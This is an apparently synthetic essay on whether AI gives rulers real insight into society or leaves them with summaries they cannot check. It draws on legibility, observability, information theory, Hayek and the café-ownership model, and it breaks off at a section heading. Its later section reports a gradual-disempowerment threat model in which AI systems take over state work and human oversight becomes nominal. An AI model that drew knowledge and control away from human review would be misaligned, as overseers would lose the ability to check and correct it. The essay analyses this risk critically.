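# Whether AI lets human rulers see society, or leaves them with summaries they cannot check

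## What it means for a ruler to see a society

Governments have always worked from incomplete information about the people they govern. A finance minister does not meet the taxpayers, and a legislator cannot read every letter from the public, so both depend on registers, statistics and briefings that other people prepare. Officials now hand part of this work to large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to process and produce ordinary language. The models go through tax records, interviews, public comments and a government's own files, and officials receive a report on the contents.

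A "ruler" in this debate is anyone with the authority to steer a society or part of it, such as a minister, a legislator, a judge or a senior official. On the restoration view, AI gives rulers a detailed picture of society that they lacked or had lost. On the displacement view, AI systems take in that detail, but rulers see only outputs that they cannot check against evidence the system did not select. People who hold a mixed view reject both accounts. They expect AI to replace old blind spots with new ones and to set off a fight over who benefits.

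Whether AI lets rulers see a society depends largely on what "seeing" one requires. Historians of the state ask what a government can read, while control engineers, who had power stations and aircraft in mind, ask what an observer can work out from measurements.

### Legibility and the land register

Legibility is the historians' term for the degree to which a society has a form that its government can read and act on. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. Scott writes that the premodern state was "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, their harvests, where they lived or even who they were. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV so that the king could review the condition of his whole realm in an hour without leaving his office.

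Local customs about land show why rulers found societies hard to see. Scott describes an imaginary village based on real practices in Southeast Asia. Families have the right to farm particular plots during the main growing season, and every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After the harvest, the fields become common land for gleaning and grazing. A tree belongs to the family that planted it, wherever it stands, but anyone may keep the fruit that falls from it. If a storm brings the tree down, the family takes the trunk, the immediate neighbours take the branches, and a poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. Many of these rules change in a bad year.

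The villagers have no trouble with these rules, but a tax official in the capital cannot use them. The official needs one name to bill for each field, and the rules are different in the next village.

States solved the problem with the cadastral map, a scale survey of all landholdings, and a register that links each numbered lot to one owner who owes the tax on it. The map is useful because it shows only the boundaries of each parcel, so the same format fits every village in the country and a new official can use it from a desk. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps, which represent only the slice of society that interests the official observer. A field registered as wheat might also supply a village with bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms, but the record left out these uses, along with the seven-year redistribution and the claim on fallen fruit.

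Courts and police enforced the register, so the loss on paper became a loss in practice. When the British administration in India made the people who paid the land tax into full owners, millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary access to the land. Scott acknowledges that customary arrangements could be harsh. In his imagined village, wives who have not yet borne children get no food during a severe famine and must return to the villages they came from. He also says that legibility makes public-health measures and relief for the poor possible.

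The state discarded local detail in large part because it had too few clerks to process it, but Scott's own evidence points to political reasons too. In Napoleonic France, a deputy named Lalouette proposed to gather information on all local land practices, classify them and give them the force of law. The practices varied from farm to farm and from year to year, so any written version would have been partly arbitrary, and local notables stood to gain from deciding which version counted. The plan also threatened officials who wanted to replace local variety with a single national property system. It never became law, and although more clerks would have helped Lalouette handle the variety, they would not have helped him overcome his opponents.

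### What changes when a machine can read the detail

Machines that read ordinary language weaken the clerical half of this explanation. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) builds on Scott and defines legibility as what a system can perceive, represent or process. It argues that large institutions have until now been able to process only "thin" descriptions, which are standardised numbers such as gross domestic product or a hospital's readmission rate. "Thick" descriptions, which keep the context that gives an act its meaning, needed human readers, and no institution could employ enough of them. Language models can do at least part of that reading. The paper is a position paper, and it lists keeping the context intact among the open problems.

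Older forms of machine learning had already moved some way in this direction. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade observe that algorithms sort unstructured data and discard much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Their example is Netflix, which places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities". But Farrell and Fourcade add that people often find the resulting categories hard to grasp. Anyone can understand "married" or "Irish", whereas a lender's model may weigh the average battery level of an applicant's phone, and the specialists who build such systems often cannot explain how they work.

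Suppose Lalouette had had a language model. It could have gone through deeds, petitions and court records in every dialect of France and kept a separate description of each village, without forcing them all into one grid. It would still have missed customs that nobody had written down (the economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point about knowledge dispersed among individuals). And no minister could have read tens of thousands of village descriptions, so someone or something would have had to condense them into a few pages.

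The old state simplified information when collecting it, because its files could not hold the detail. A state with AI can keep the detail and simplify later, when it reports to a person. Both are forms of coarse-graining, which means replacing a complex thing with a simpler representation that keeps only some of its features. Nobody in the capital had the detail that a cadastral map left out, but an AI system may store detail that the minister reading its report does not have.

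### Observability

Engineers can determine exactly, at least for simple systems, whether someone who receives only a few figures can recover the detail behind them. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is observable if one can work out its inner state from its measured outputs. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept in 1960. The equivalent question for government is whether a ruler can work out the state of society from the information they receive.

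Suppose a country has two regions, one with 60 jobs and the other with 40, and its ruler sees only the national total of 100. If neither region ever changes, every report will show 100, as it would if the split were 10 and 90. The ruler therefore cannot learn the split from these reports, however many there are.

Now let the first region stay as it is while the second loses half its jobs each period. The totals are 100 and then 80. Someone who knows the halving rule can reason that the 20 missing jobs must be half of what the second region had. It therefore had 40, and the first region had 60. The ruler's instruments are no better than before, and the official statistics still contain one number per period. The extra information comes from the fact that the regions behave differently, together with knowledge of how they differ. (If both regions halved, the totals would be 100, 50 and 25 whatever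 the split.)

Mathematicians use a rank condition to test whether the split can be recovered from the totals. They build a matrix with one row per period, showing how that period's total depends on the two starting numbers. The rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1) if nothing changes, and (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) if the second number halves. The split can be recovered exactly when the matrix has rank 2, meaning its rows give two independent equations for the two unknowns. The unchanging country's matrix has rank 1, so its split cannot be recovered.

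An official might instead wrongly believe that the second region keeps 80 per cent of its jobs each period. The same 20 missing jobs would then look like a fifth of that region's total, and the official would conclude that the second region started with 100 jobs and the first with none. This answer fits both totals and the arithmetic is correct, so the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. An official who acted on it would send help to the wrong place.

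The same two figures are thus enough for a machine that has the right model of the economy, useless to an official who has no model, and misleading to one who trusts a wrong model. The misled official can discover the mistake by waiting for the third period, when the true total is 70 but the 80 per cent rule predicts 64. A careful person can even use the third figure to find the right rule, provided that one region is stable and the other shrinks at a constant rate. The total fell by 20 and then by 10, so the shrinking region halves each period.

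A system can pass the rank test but be so close to failing it that small errors in real measurements produce large errors in the answer. Suppose the second region lost only 2 per cent of its jobs each period. The totals would be 100 and 99.2, and the split would still be recoverable in principle. But if a clerk rounded the second total to 99, the calculation would put 50 jobs in the second region instead of the actual 40.

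Whether a summary is enough also depends on what the ruler needs to know. A minister who sets a national budget may need only the total, which then leaves out nothing she needs, even in the unchanging country. The total is not enough when she has to decide which region gets a training centre.

### The chain from society to ruler

In the two-region case the ruler at least saw the raw totals. With AI in between, information passes through more hands. Something happens in society; some of it leaves a trace in data, such as a tax return, a complaint or a satellite image; a model processes the data; the model produces a summary; and the ruler reads the summary and forms a belief. In symbols:

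S → D → M → Z → R

Information about a society reaches its ruler through the chain S → D → M → Z → R, where S is the state of society, D the data, M what the model holds after processing the data, Z the summary, and R what the ruler ends up believing. Information can be lost at each step. Villagers may hide a field from the assessor (S to D), the model may misread a dialect word (D to M), the summary may leave out a minority's complaint (M to Z), or a tired minister may skip a page of the summary (Z to R).

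Information theory puts a limit on such chains. It measures what one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, written I(S;Z): the amount by which knowing the summary reduces one's uncertainty about society. The unit is the bit. The uncertainty of a choice among m equally likely possibilities, as Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, sets out, is the logarithm of m, so four equally likely possibilities amount to two bits. The limit itself is the data-processing inequality, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves in a few lines. If the summary depends on society only by way of the data, then

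I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;D)

A summary cannot contain more information about society than the data it was made from, and a ruler who has only the summary cannot know more about society than it contains. Yao Xie writes in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The summary contains as much information about society as the data only when the data would add nothing about society for someone who already has the summary.

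Suppose that a district's harvest is either good or bad and its taxes are either paid or unpaid, with all four combinations equally likely. The files record both facts, which is two bits of information, but the summary mentions only the taxes, which is one bit. The ruler cannot find out how the harvest went by rereading the summary, passing it to an analyst or feeding it to a second AI system.

Asking the first system a follow-up question can help, since M may hold more than Z did, but this raises the limit only to what the model took from the data. A model that has misread the files will answer the follow-up from the same misreading. A language model also draws on what it absorbed in training, so D includes the training text as well as the government's files, and the ruler rarely knows which of the two a given sentence in the summary rests on.

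What does lift the limit is an independent channel, a source of information about society that does not pass through the AI system in question. An inspector's visit would do, or a letter from a farmer, or the ruler's own memory of the district. Call it W. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(S;Z,W) = I(S;Z) + I(S;W|Z)

where the last term is whatever W reveals about society that the summary did not. It is never negative, and in the example above a farmer's truthful letter about the harvest would supply the missing bit.

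In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott describes an outsider who enters an illegible community and has to rely on a "local tracker". The guide can manipulate the outsider, who has no other reliable source of direction. Early modern kings relied in the same way on nobles and clergy to tell them about local conditions, and Scott notes that these informants took full advantage of it.

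### What the inequality leaves out

Taken alone, the data-processing inequality makes every summary look like a loss, because it doesn't account for the effort of reading. It describes an ideal reader who can extract all the information in any text. A minister with a free afternoon will learn more about the harvest from a one-page digest than from the thousands of boxes of petitions it summarizes, even though the petitions contain more information.

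*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to what an observer with limited computing power can compute. On this measure, processing data can create information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in fundamental physics, surveys such measures and describes another that divides information into structure that a learner with limited resources can pick up and a remainder that the learner cannot tell from noise. A data centre can therefore find many patterns in an archive that looks almost like noise to the official who owns it.

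This is the best theoretical reason to expect AI to help rulers, but the earlier limit still applies. The digest increases how much information the minister can use, but from the digest alone she still cannot learn more than it contains. She also depends on it, because if she doesn't have time to read all the boxes, she cannot check the digest against all of them. She can open a few at random and read the petitions without relying on the model, but she will still miss any custom that no petition mentions.

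The mathematics also doesn't measure whether reports are true. A system could report "good harvest" whenever the harvest was bad and "bad harvest" whenever it was good. Its reports would carry complete information, because anyone who knew they were reversed could work out how the harvest had gone. A ruler who took them at face value would be wrong every time. The official with the 80 per cent rule had much the same problem, having sufficient figures but interpreting them wrongly.

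### Three separate questions

For these reasons, "does AI let rulers see society?" is too broad to answer as a single question. It combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the machine sees society, meaning that the data and the model's information about how society works are together enough to determine the facts that matter. The machine that recovers the regional figures of 60 and 40 from two totals sees the regions in this sense, whether or not it is aware of them.

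Another question is whether the ruler learns what the machine has detected. The same machine might report only that national employment fell by 20 per cent. That would be correct, but the minister still wouldn't know about the split.

The remaining question is whether the ruler can tell when the machine is wrong. A system with the 80 per cent rule could give a minister its whole finding, no jobs in one region and 100 in the other, in clear prose and with its working attached. She would still need the third period's total, or a telephone call to somebody in the first region, to discover that the finding was false.

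The restoration view is correct only if the answer to each of the first two questions is yes. A ruler who intends to act on the picture also needs the answer to the third to be yes. Defenders of the displacement view answer yes to the first question but deny that a yes to the other two follows. On the mixed view, the answers depend on the observer and the subject.

States were getting the third question wrong before AI existed. In the last years of the Russian empire, reformers tried to turn the villages' scattered strips of land into compact farms that officials could map and assess. Some of these consolidations existed only on paper, and the farmers kept working their old strips. During the First World War, the government had to requisition grain and draft animals, but nobody knew what a reasonable levy was. Some farmers were ruined while others hoarded, and Scott treats that damage as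 the best evidence that the countryside had never become legible to the central government.

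## The case that AI gives rulers a detailed view

The Russian officials who requisitioned grain during the First World War lacked facts that the farmers had. On the restoration view, AI can bring such facts to the centre and can help the people there understand what their own agencies do with them. Economists have developed the first claim, mostly with companies in mind. The second comes from a legal scholar who studies how courts and legislatures oversee government agencies.

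### Hayek's knowledge problem

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the centre lacks these facts because nobody ever has them all in one place. They exist as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. One person knows of a machine that stands idle part of the time, another knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies, and a shipper earns his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek was responding to economists who believed that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy.

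Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. This knowledge also fits badly into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

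The man on the spot also needs information from elsewhere, and Hayek argues that prices provide it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A price is an extreme case of coarse-graining, but it is enough for a manufacturer who only has to decide how much tin to buy. An economy can therefore run without anyone seeing all of it. A ruler who wants to know why the tin works are laying people off needs more information than the price provides.

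Even if all this knowledge reached the capital, somebody would have to take it in, and people have limited time, memory and attention. The American social scientist Herbert Simon called this limit bounded rationality. Because of it, people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI lowers two barriers to central control, Hayek's problem and Simon's. Their argument is partly a forecast, because it concerns "transformative" AI, which could do all the cognitive work that humans can do. But existing language models already weaken one of Hayek's premises. He wrote that local knowledge could not reach a central authority "in statistical form", and a language model can get it from ordinary text, such as a depot manager's emails.

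### A headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue from a model of ownership. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree on who will own the cafés' equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the earnings, and each person's share depends on what they could have produced alone or with only some of the others. Because the others take part of the gain from each person's effort, everyone makes less effort than would be best for the group. An ownership arrangement is better if it gives people stronger reasons to make an effort.

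The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (at least 1), measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α (between 0 and 1), is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could produce without headquarters.

Suppose a little extra effort by one manager would add 60 dollars if she worked with headquarters and only her own café were involved. The model divides earnings according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the two managers and headquarters could join the business. In three of these orders, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and adds what she and headquarters can produce together. In the other two, she joins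 last, and her contribution is the same whoever owns the equipment, so these orders do not affect the comparison.

If she owns her equipment and α is 0.2, she can produce 12 dollars alone. Half of that is 6 dollars, and a sixth of the 60 dollars is 10, so her reward for the effort is 16 dollars. If headquarters owns everything, she can produce nothing alone, but her work with headquarters is worth λ times as much and her reward is 10λ. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ is above 1.6. The general rule, Proposition 1 in the paper, is that central ownership produces more if

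λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so the condition concerns only the managers. It is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still do better below the threshold if headquarters' contribution matters enough. Any gain from coordination favours central ownership when α is 0, but when α is 1, coordination has to make the manager's effort more than four times as valuable to meet the condition.

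Proposition 2 adds Hayek's problem. Each manager now has local knowledge that she cannot hand over, and her oven is useless without it. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, it cannot run one manager's café by working only with the other manager. The multiplier λ therefore drops out of each manager's reward, which is 10 dollars under central ownership and 16 dollars if she owns the oven. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership produces more, however large λ is.

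If AI makes the local knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge. The multiplier and the threshold of 1.6 then apply again. This alone does not make central control better. With a λ of 1.3 and an α of 0.2, Proposition 1 does not determine whether central or local control is better.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes knowledge transferable. Text recognition makes paper archives searchable. Systems trained on transcripts, eye-tracking data and vehicle recordings pick up skills that experienced people have but cannot put into words. AI also finds patterns that people never knew, which the economists call "machine-native knowledge". They update Hayek's examples with the American retailer Walmart. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which stock was surplus and which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but machine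 learning on sales data can let Walmart's head office know these things better than the shopkeeper.

The same reasoning can apply to a government. Suppose two district offices control floodgates on one river. Neither can do much if the other opens its gates at the wrong moment, so α is low and λ is high. A system that brought the water levels and the gatekeepers' know-how to a national control room would strengthen the case for central control. Two village schools a hundred miles apart have little to coordinate, so the case for running them from the capital would remain weak even if the ministry had every teacher's notes.

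### How much a headquarters can take in

Simon's limit comes in when the chain has many cafés. Let there be N of them, and let headquarters be able to process information about only K at a time. It gains from coordination only where it has processed the information. Proposition 3 says that, if the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 1.2 if headquarters can process all 100, 2.4 if it can process 50, and 12 if it can process only 10. Central control can therefore fail because of limited attention, even when all local knowledge is transferable. AI raises K because a model can take in hundreds of pages or more at once and look up facts in far larger stores.

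Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite early evidence from firms that used older information technology to centralise decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales was under 15 per cent in the 1970s and later rose to over 40 per cent.

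The two economists say only that these trends are consistent with their argument. Market concentration has other possible causes, and most of the examples are older than language models. A shop is also easy to monitor from a distance. Scanners count every item sold, and if head office orders too many cookies, it can see the mistake the same day from the unsold trays. But a welfare ministry that wrongly cuts off a group of claimants may hear nothing from them for months. In the newest example, the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop, but the model failed to make a profit and made some absurdly bad choices.

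Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. People still read faces and handle rare cases better than machines do, and some tastes are too idiosyncratic to predict, though the economists expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Signals take time to travel, which matters in stock trading and even more in controlling a rover on Mars. Laws may require a human decision, and many people would want a human judge even if the law didn't require one.

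They also concede that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, when people have to react quickly to what is in front of them. This is a larger concession than they make it sound. If Hayek was right that economic problems come from change, turbulence is the case he cared about most. For rulers, turbulence includes wars and epidemics, when they most need an accurate picture.

### From companies to states

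Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the argument to the state. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AGI could let them monitor and predict social trends from large streams of data in real time. It could also improve what legislators learn from voters. One member of parliament now has to represent the views of an entire constituency, and they think AGI could allow a much richer exchange.

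They don't regard a clearer view as a benefit in itself. They use the "narrow corridor" framework of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only if the state is strong enough to keep order but not so strong that it overpowers society. A clearer view could push a state towards overpowering society, while private groups using AI could outgrow the state's ability to govern them.

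Their survey of AI in practice describes a tax department that used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the warnings and acting on them.

The AI-policy writer Dean Ball expects AI to fix that kind of failure. *Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) describes how a chief executive's order loses something at each layer of management, because somebody misunderstands it, or dislikes it and carries it out half-heartedly. If each of four layers passed on 90 per cent of an order's content, about 66 per cent would reach the bottom. Ball thinks AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out office work, will eliminate this loss for many business processes and reduce it for many others. He also expects information to travel up to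 the leadership "in high fidelity". He notes that the technology is arriving just as Donald Trump and his party advance the theory of a "unitary executive", under which a president has full command of the executive branch, and that AI may make such command more possible than anyone imagined.

AI agents that reliably carried out orders would help a ruler see whether a policy works. When officials quietly ignore an order, the ruler cannot tell a bad policy from one that nobody carried out. The Russian land reformers had this problem with farms that existed only on paper. But officials sometimes stall because they know an order will fail in their district, and their resistance is then a warning. Agents that obeyed at once would give no such warning unless someone had designed them to raise objections.

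Ball expects daily life to become easier to understand and control, but he thinks society at large may feel "more disordered and less legible" once every person, firm and government has agents. He also expects humans to give up some control of the economy.

### Seeing into the government itself

Legislators and judges also need to know what the government's own agencies are doing. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American institutions have been stuck in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission that year to regulate the railways, because legislators and judges lacked the expertise to decide what a fair freight rate was. The commission had that expertise, but the same legislators and judges were then poorly equipped to decide whether its experts were doing a good job.

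The problem returned whenever government took on a more technical task. While the Supreme Court was deliberating over *Chevron*, an air pollution case that became the basis for deferring to agencies, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts could not judge the science, so they checked whether the agency had followed procedure by compiling a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Agencies protected themselves by compiling longer records, which were even harder to understand. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 public comments and published a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks both capability and accountability have suffered.

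He uses "scrutability" for how easily overseers and the public can understand what government does, why it does it, and who is responsible. He describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, since it concerns how well society can read its government. Scrutability does not guarantee accountability, but people cannot hold an agency to account for a decision they cannot understand.

Earlier technologies such as punch cards and computers produced more records, but scarce human experts still had to read them. Caputo thinks general-purpose AI is different because it can help interpret the records, by putting technical material into plain language, identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion and answering questions about a large file. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate. The system might also alert her that a new rule interprets "stationary source"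 in a way that extends an agency's power over pollution. If this works, the effort needed to understand government will grow more slowly than government's complexity, and an agency could become more capable without becoming harder to oversee.

Caputo divides administrative action into three types, and he is most hopeful about AI in high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as disability claims, licences and permits. In these, an official applies fixed criteria to the facts of a case. AI could find evidence that the official missed, flag inconsistent decisions and tell a rejected claimant, who today gets a form letter, what her claim lacked. It could also make errors easier to correct. When a court overturns one biased adjudicator among thousands, the system hardly changes, but a correction to a shared model applies to every later case. An error in the model would spread in the same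 way, which Caputo lists among the risks.

Technical rulemaking, such as setting an air-quality standard, is harder because an agency has to combine epidemiology, economics and policy judgement. AI could group the 700,000 comments by the issues they raise and trace each claim to its source in the record. AI cannot remove scientific uncertainty, so Caputo wants it to make the experts' judgement easier to examine, not replace it.

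He is most cautious about choices between values, such as how much privacy to give up for security or how to weigh a drug's safety against patients' access to it. More information does not settle these choices. AI could show who gains and who loses from each option, but he warns of "values laundering", in which a contested choice appears to be a neutral technical result. A minister reading the result might not notice that it involved a choice.

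Caputo partly acknowledges a weakness in his case. Agencies mostly control the production of the records that Congress relies on, and by the data-processing inequality, an AI system that reads only an agency's record cannot recover what the agency left out. The congressional aide would understand the file better but still not know what was missing. Explanations can also mislead. Caputo says that a letter refusing benefits should give the actual reasons for the refusal, not a justification written afterwards to discourage an appeal, and he adds that letters written by humans have the same defect. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers the present system, but it does not show that the AI's letter would be accurate.

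No one yet knows whether AI reduces the work of understanding agencies faster than it adds to their complexity. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, and Caputo notes that the government is adopting the technology while reducing its expert workforce. He presents the outcome he describes as possible but says politics may prevent it, and he proposes legal rules for documenting and auditing the agencies' systems.

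### Whether the ruler gets what the machine has

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the café model, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way knowledge will move. He observes that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, which understands marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow a manual. AI could pass that expertise to the café manager, who might then forecast demand and manage her stock without the franchise. He adds that one person with AI may be able to do work that used to need whole departments, and that the technology is spreading quickly. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

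In the model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but reply that the centre will still have the advantage where α is low and λ is high. That follows from Proposition 1, but it does not answer Goldfarb's argument that α will not stay low. Whether AI changes α or λ more is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between floodgates and cafés.

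Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one organization supports conclusions about command economies. One reason to share this doubt is that the headquarters and managers in the model choose their ownership arrangement together, whereas taxpayers have no such choice with the tax office and may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek's remark that others can use a person's special knowledge only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to him. Hayek's sentence goes on: "or are made with his active coöperation". So he allowed that a central authority could use local knowledge if the people who had it were willing to help, which a state cannot take for granted.

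Decentralization would not necessarily prevent rulers from seeing what people do. Thousands of small sellers can make their own decisions on a platform that records every sale, and a government with access to those records might see their business in detail without directing it. The restoration view faces a more serious difficulty inside headquarters.

The model treats headquarters as a single party that can use local knowledge once it owns it, with no separate step in which an executive has to learn what the AI system holds. In the chain from society to ruler, this assumes that M, what the AI model holds, and R, what the ruler believes, are the same. The assumption does little harm for a café chain, because the ovens can bake the right number of cookies even if no executive knows why that number is right. But a minister can control a system's knowledge without having seen the society it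 describes.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe machine-native knowledge as "patterns no human could feasibly enumerate", with examples that include fraud detection and movements in financial markets within microseconds. A headquarters can own such patterns and profit from them, but its directors cannot learn them all by reading a report. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, a human limit they call "more or less fixed". When AI raises K, the machine's processing capacity grows but the executive's does not. At 60 bits per second, an official who spent an eight-hour day on the 700,000 air-quality comments would have about two and a half bits for each, enough to sort it into one of five categories.

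The model can be extended to include machine errors that nobody at headquarters can detect. If only a fraction g of the gain from coordination survives these errors, the multiplier falls from λ to 1 + g(λ − 1). With a λ of 2 and an α of 0.2, Proposition 1 no longer supports central ownership if the errors destroy 40 per cent or more of the gain (g ≤ 0.6), even though all the local knowledge has reached headquarters.

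Defenders of the restoration view can reply that nobody needs to spell out a pattern to benefit from it. A doctor acts on a blood test without following the chemistry, and a minister could compare a system's forecasts with what happened later. They can also draw on Caputo's tools for translating technical material, which would have to convey the machine's knowledge to the people in charge, a step the café model leaves out. In most of his examples, people have already stated their reasons or complaints in records, and AI only has to find and explain them. The restoration view is therefore most convincing for findings that an official can recognize once somebody points them out, such as a shortage in one district or a doubtful assumption in a cost estimate. It is much less convincing when a finding rests on a pattern that nobody can put into words, because there is then no human statement to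 translate and the official can judge the system only by its results.

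## The case that only the models see

People who hold the displacement view expect findings that nobody can put into words to become more common. They argue that as AI systems improve, more of what a government knows will be held inside them, and ministers, judges and legislators will stay in office without understanding the grounds for what they sign. This can happen without anyone seizing power. Officials give up one kind of reading after another because a system does it faster and better, and each step can be sensible.

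### Office without understanding

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They mainly argue that people could gradually lose control of their institutions. Governments attend to citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. If AI systems came to produce most of the wealth and do most of the state's work, other states would also depend less on theirs.

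The process reaches politicians too. They might still "ostensibly" make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. Suppose a housing minister wants to slow evictions. One system advises her on which measures would work, another drafts the bill, and a government lawyer uses a third to check the draft against existing tenancy law. People still sign the bill, but without going back to an AI system, none of them could tell whether it will slow evictions.

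A parliament can summon and question a human official. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that the review may itself depend on more AI. An oversight board could keep meeting but have little control over the systems that carry out policy.

Rulers would have reasons to accept this. States compete, and one that keeps slower human staff may fall behind. AI administration could also be cheaper and more consistent. AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of personal conviction. Dean Ball, writing from the restoration side, described that last attraction as a president's command over his own executive branch. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate. On their account, a state could learn more about its people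 while the politicians leading it understood less.

They argue from incentives and from parallels such as the oil states, which shows that the outcome is possible but not that any government is moving toward it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they have left out most of what could prevent it. In their account, every feedback loop makes the danger worse. Jedlička finds the same gap in a later version of the view by Krook (2025), who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy until AI systems run society and nobody challenges them. Such accounts leave out the strikes, political movements and open conflict that have accompanied new technologies before. People also react to what they believe about a technology, accurate or not. Depositors can ruin a sound bank if they believe it is about to fail, and voters could turn against AI in government long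 before it had taken control of anything.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies with growing economic power would influence policy and public opinion, and that AI-equipped police could stop unrest before it grew. But Jedlička is right that their account includes no strong resistance. Still, a revolt would do less to help rulers see society than it might seem. For example, a parliament that banned a benefits system after a scandal would still need people who could read the claims.

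### What disclosure and training can cure

How much a government could repair depends on why it cannot understand how its systems work. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity. A company or agency may keep a system's workings secret. The people examining the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may work on a scale and in a way that even experts cannot follow.

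Governments can overcome secrecy by requiring disclosure. A ministry that buys a system to assess benefit claims can oblige the supplier by contract to hand over its test results and the instructions it gave the system. Some secrecy is justified, since a tax office that published its fraud model would help fraudsters, but the office can still show the model to an auditor sworn to confidentiality.

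Disclosure does not help a minister who cannot understand what she receives. Training would help her, as would employing engineers in her department whom she has reason to trust. The translation tools that Caputo hopes for would also help.

Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from scale. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how she recognises an 8 might mention two closed loops. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by numbers it adjusted during training and combines the results, without dividing the task into steps like that. A printout of those numbers would be complete and accurate, but even the most skilled engineer with full access would not find a reason in it that a person would recognise. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human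 scale.

She wrote before large language models, which can at least reply in words when asked for a reason. But the reply is another output, and reading it does not reveal what produced the earlier one.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by trade secrets, but treats their effect on the public as much the same. Someone who gets no intelligible reason for a decision will find it arbitrary even if it was accurate. For a ruler the two are very different, because she can order a supplier to open its files, but no order can make a model's weights intelligible as reasons.

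Where nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri suggests instead publishing principles for what a system will and will not do, sending short letters in plain language when much is at stake, and providing a predictable way to get a second look. These measures are meant to let the public recognise a decision as rightful, but second looks would also inform rulers. With each successful appeal, a minister learns from someone outside the system about a case it got wrong. She will still hear only from people who know they have lost something and can complain.

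### Why a sensible official stops looking

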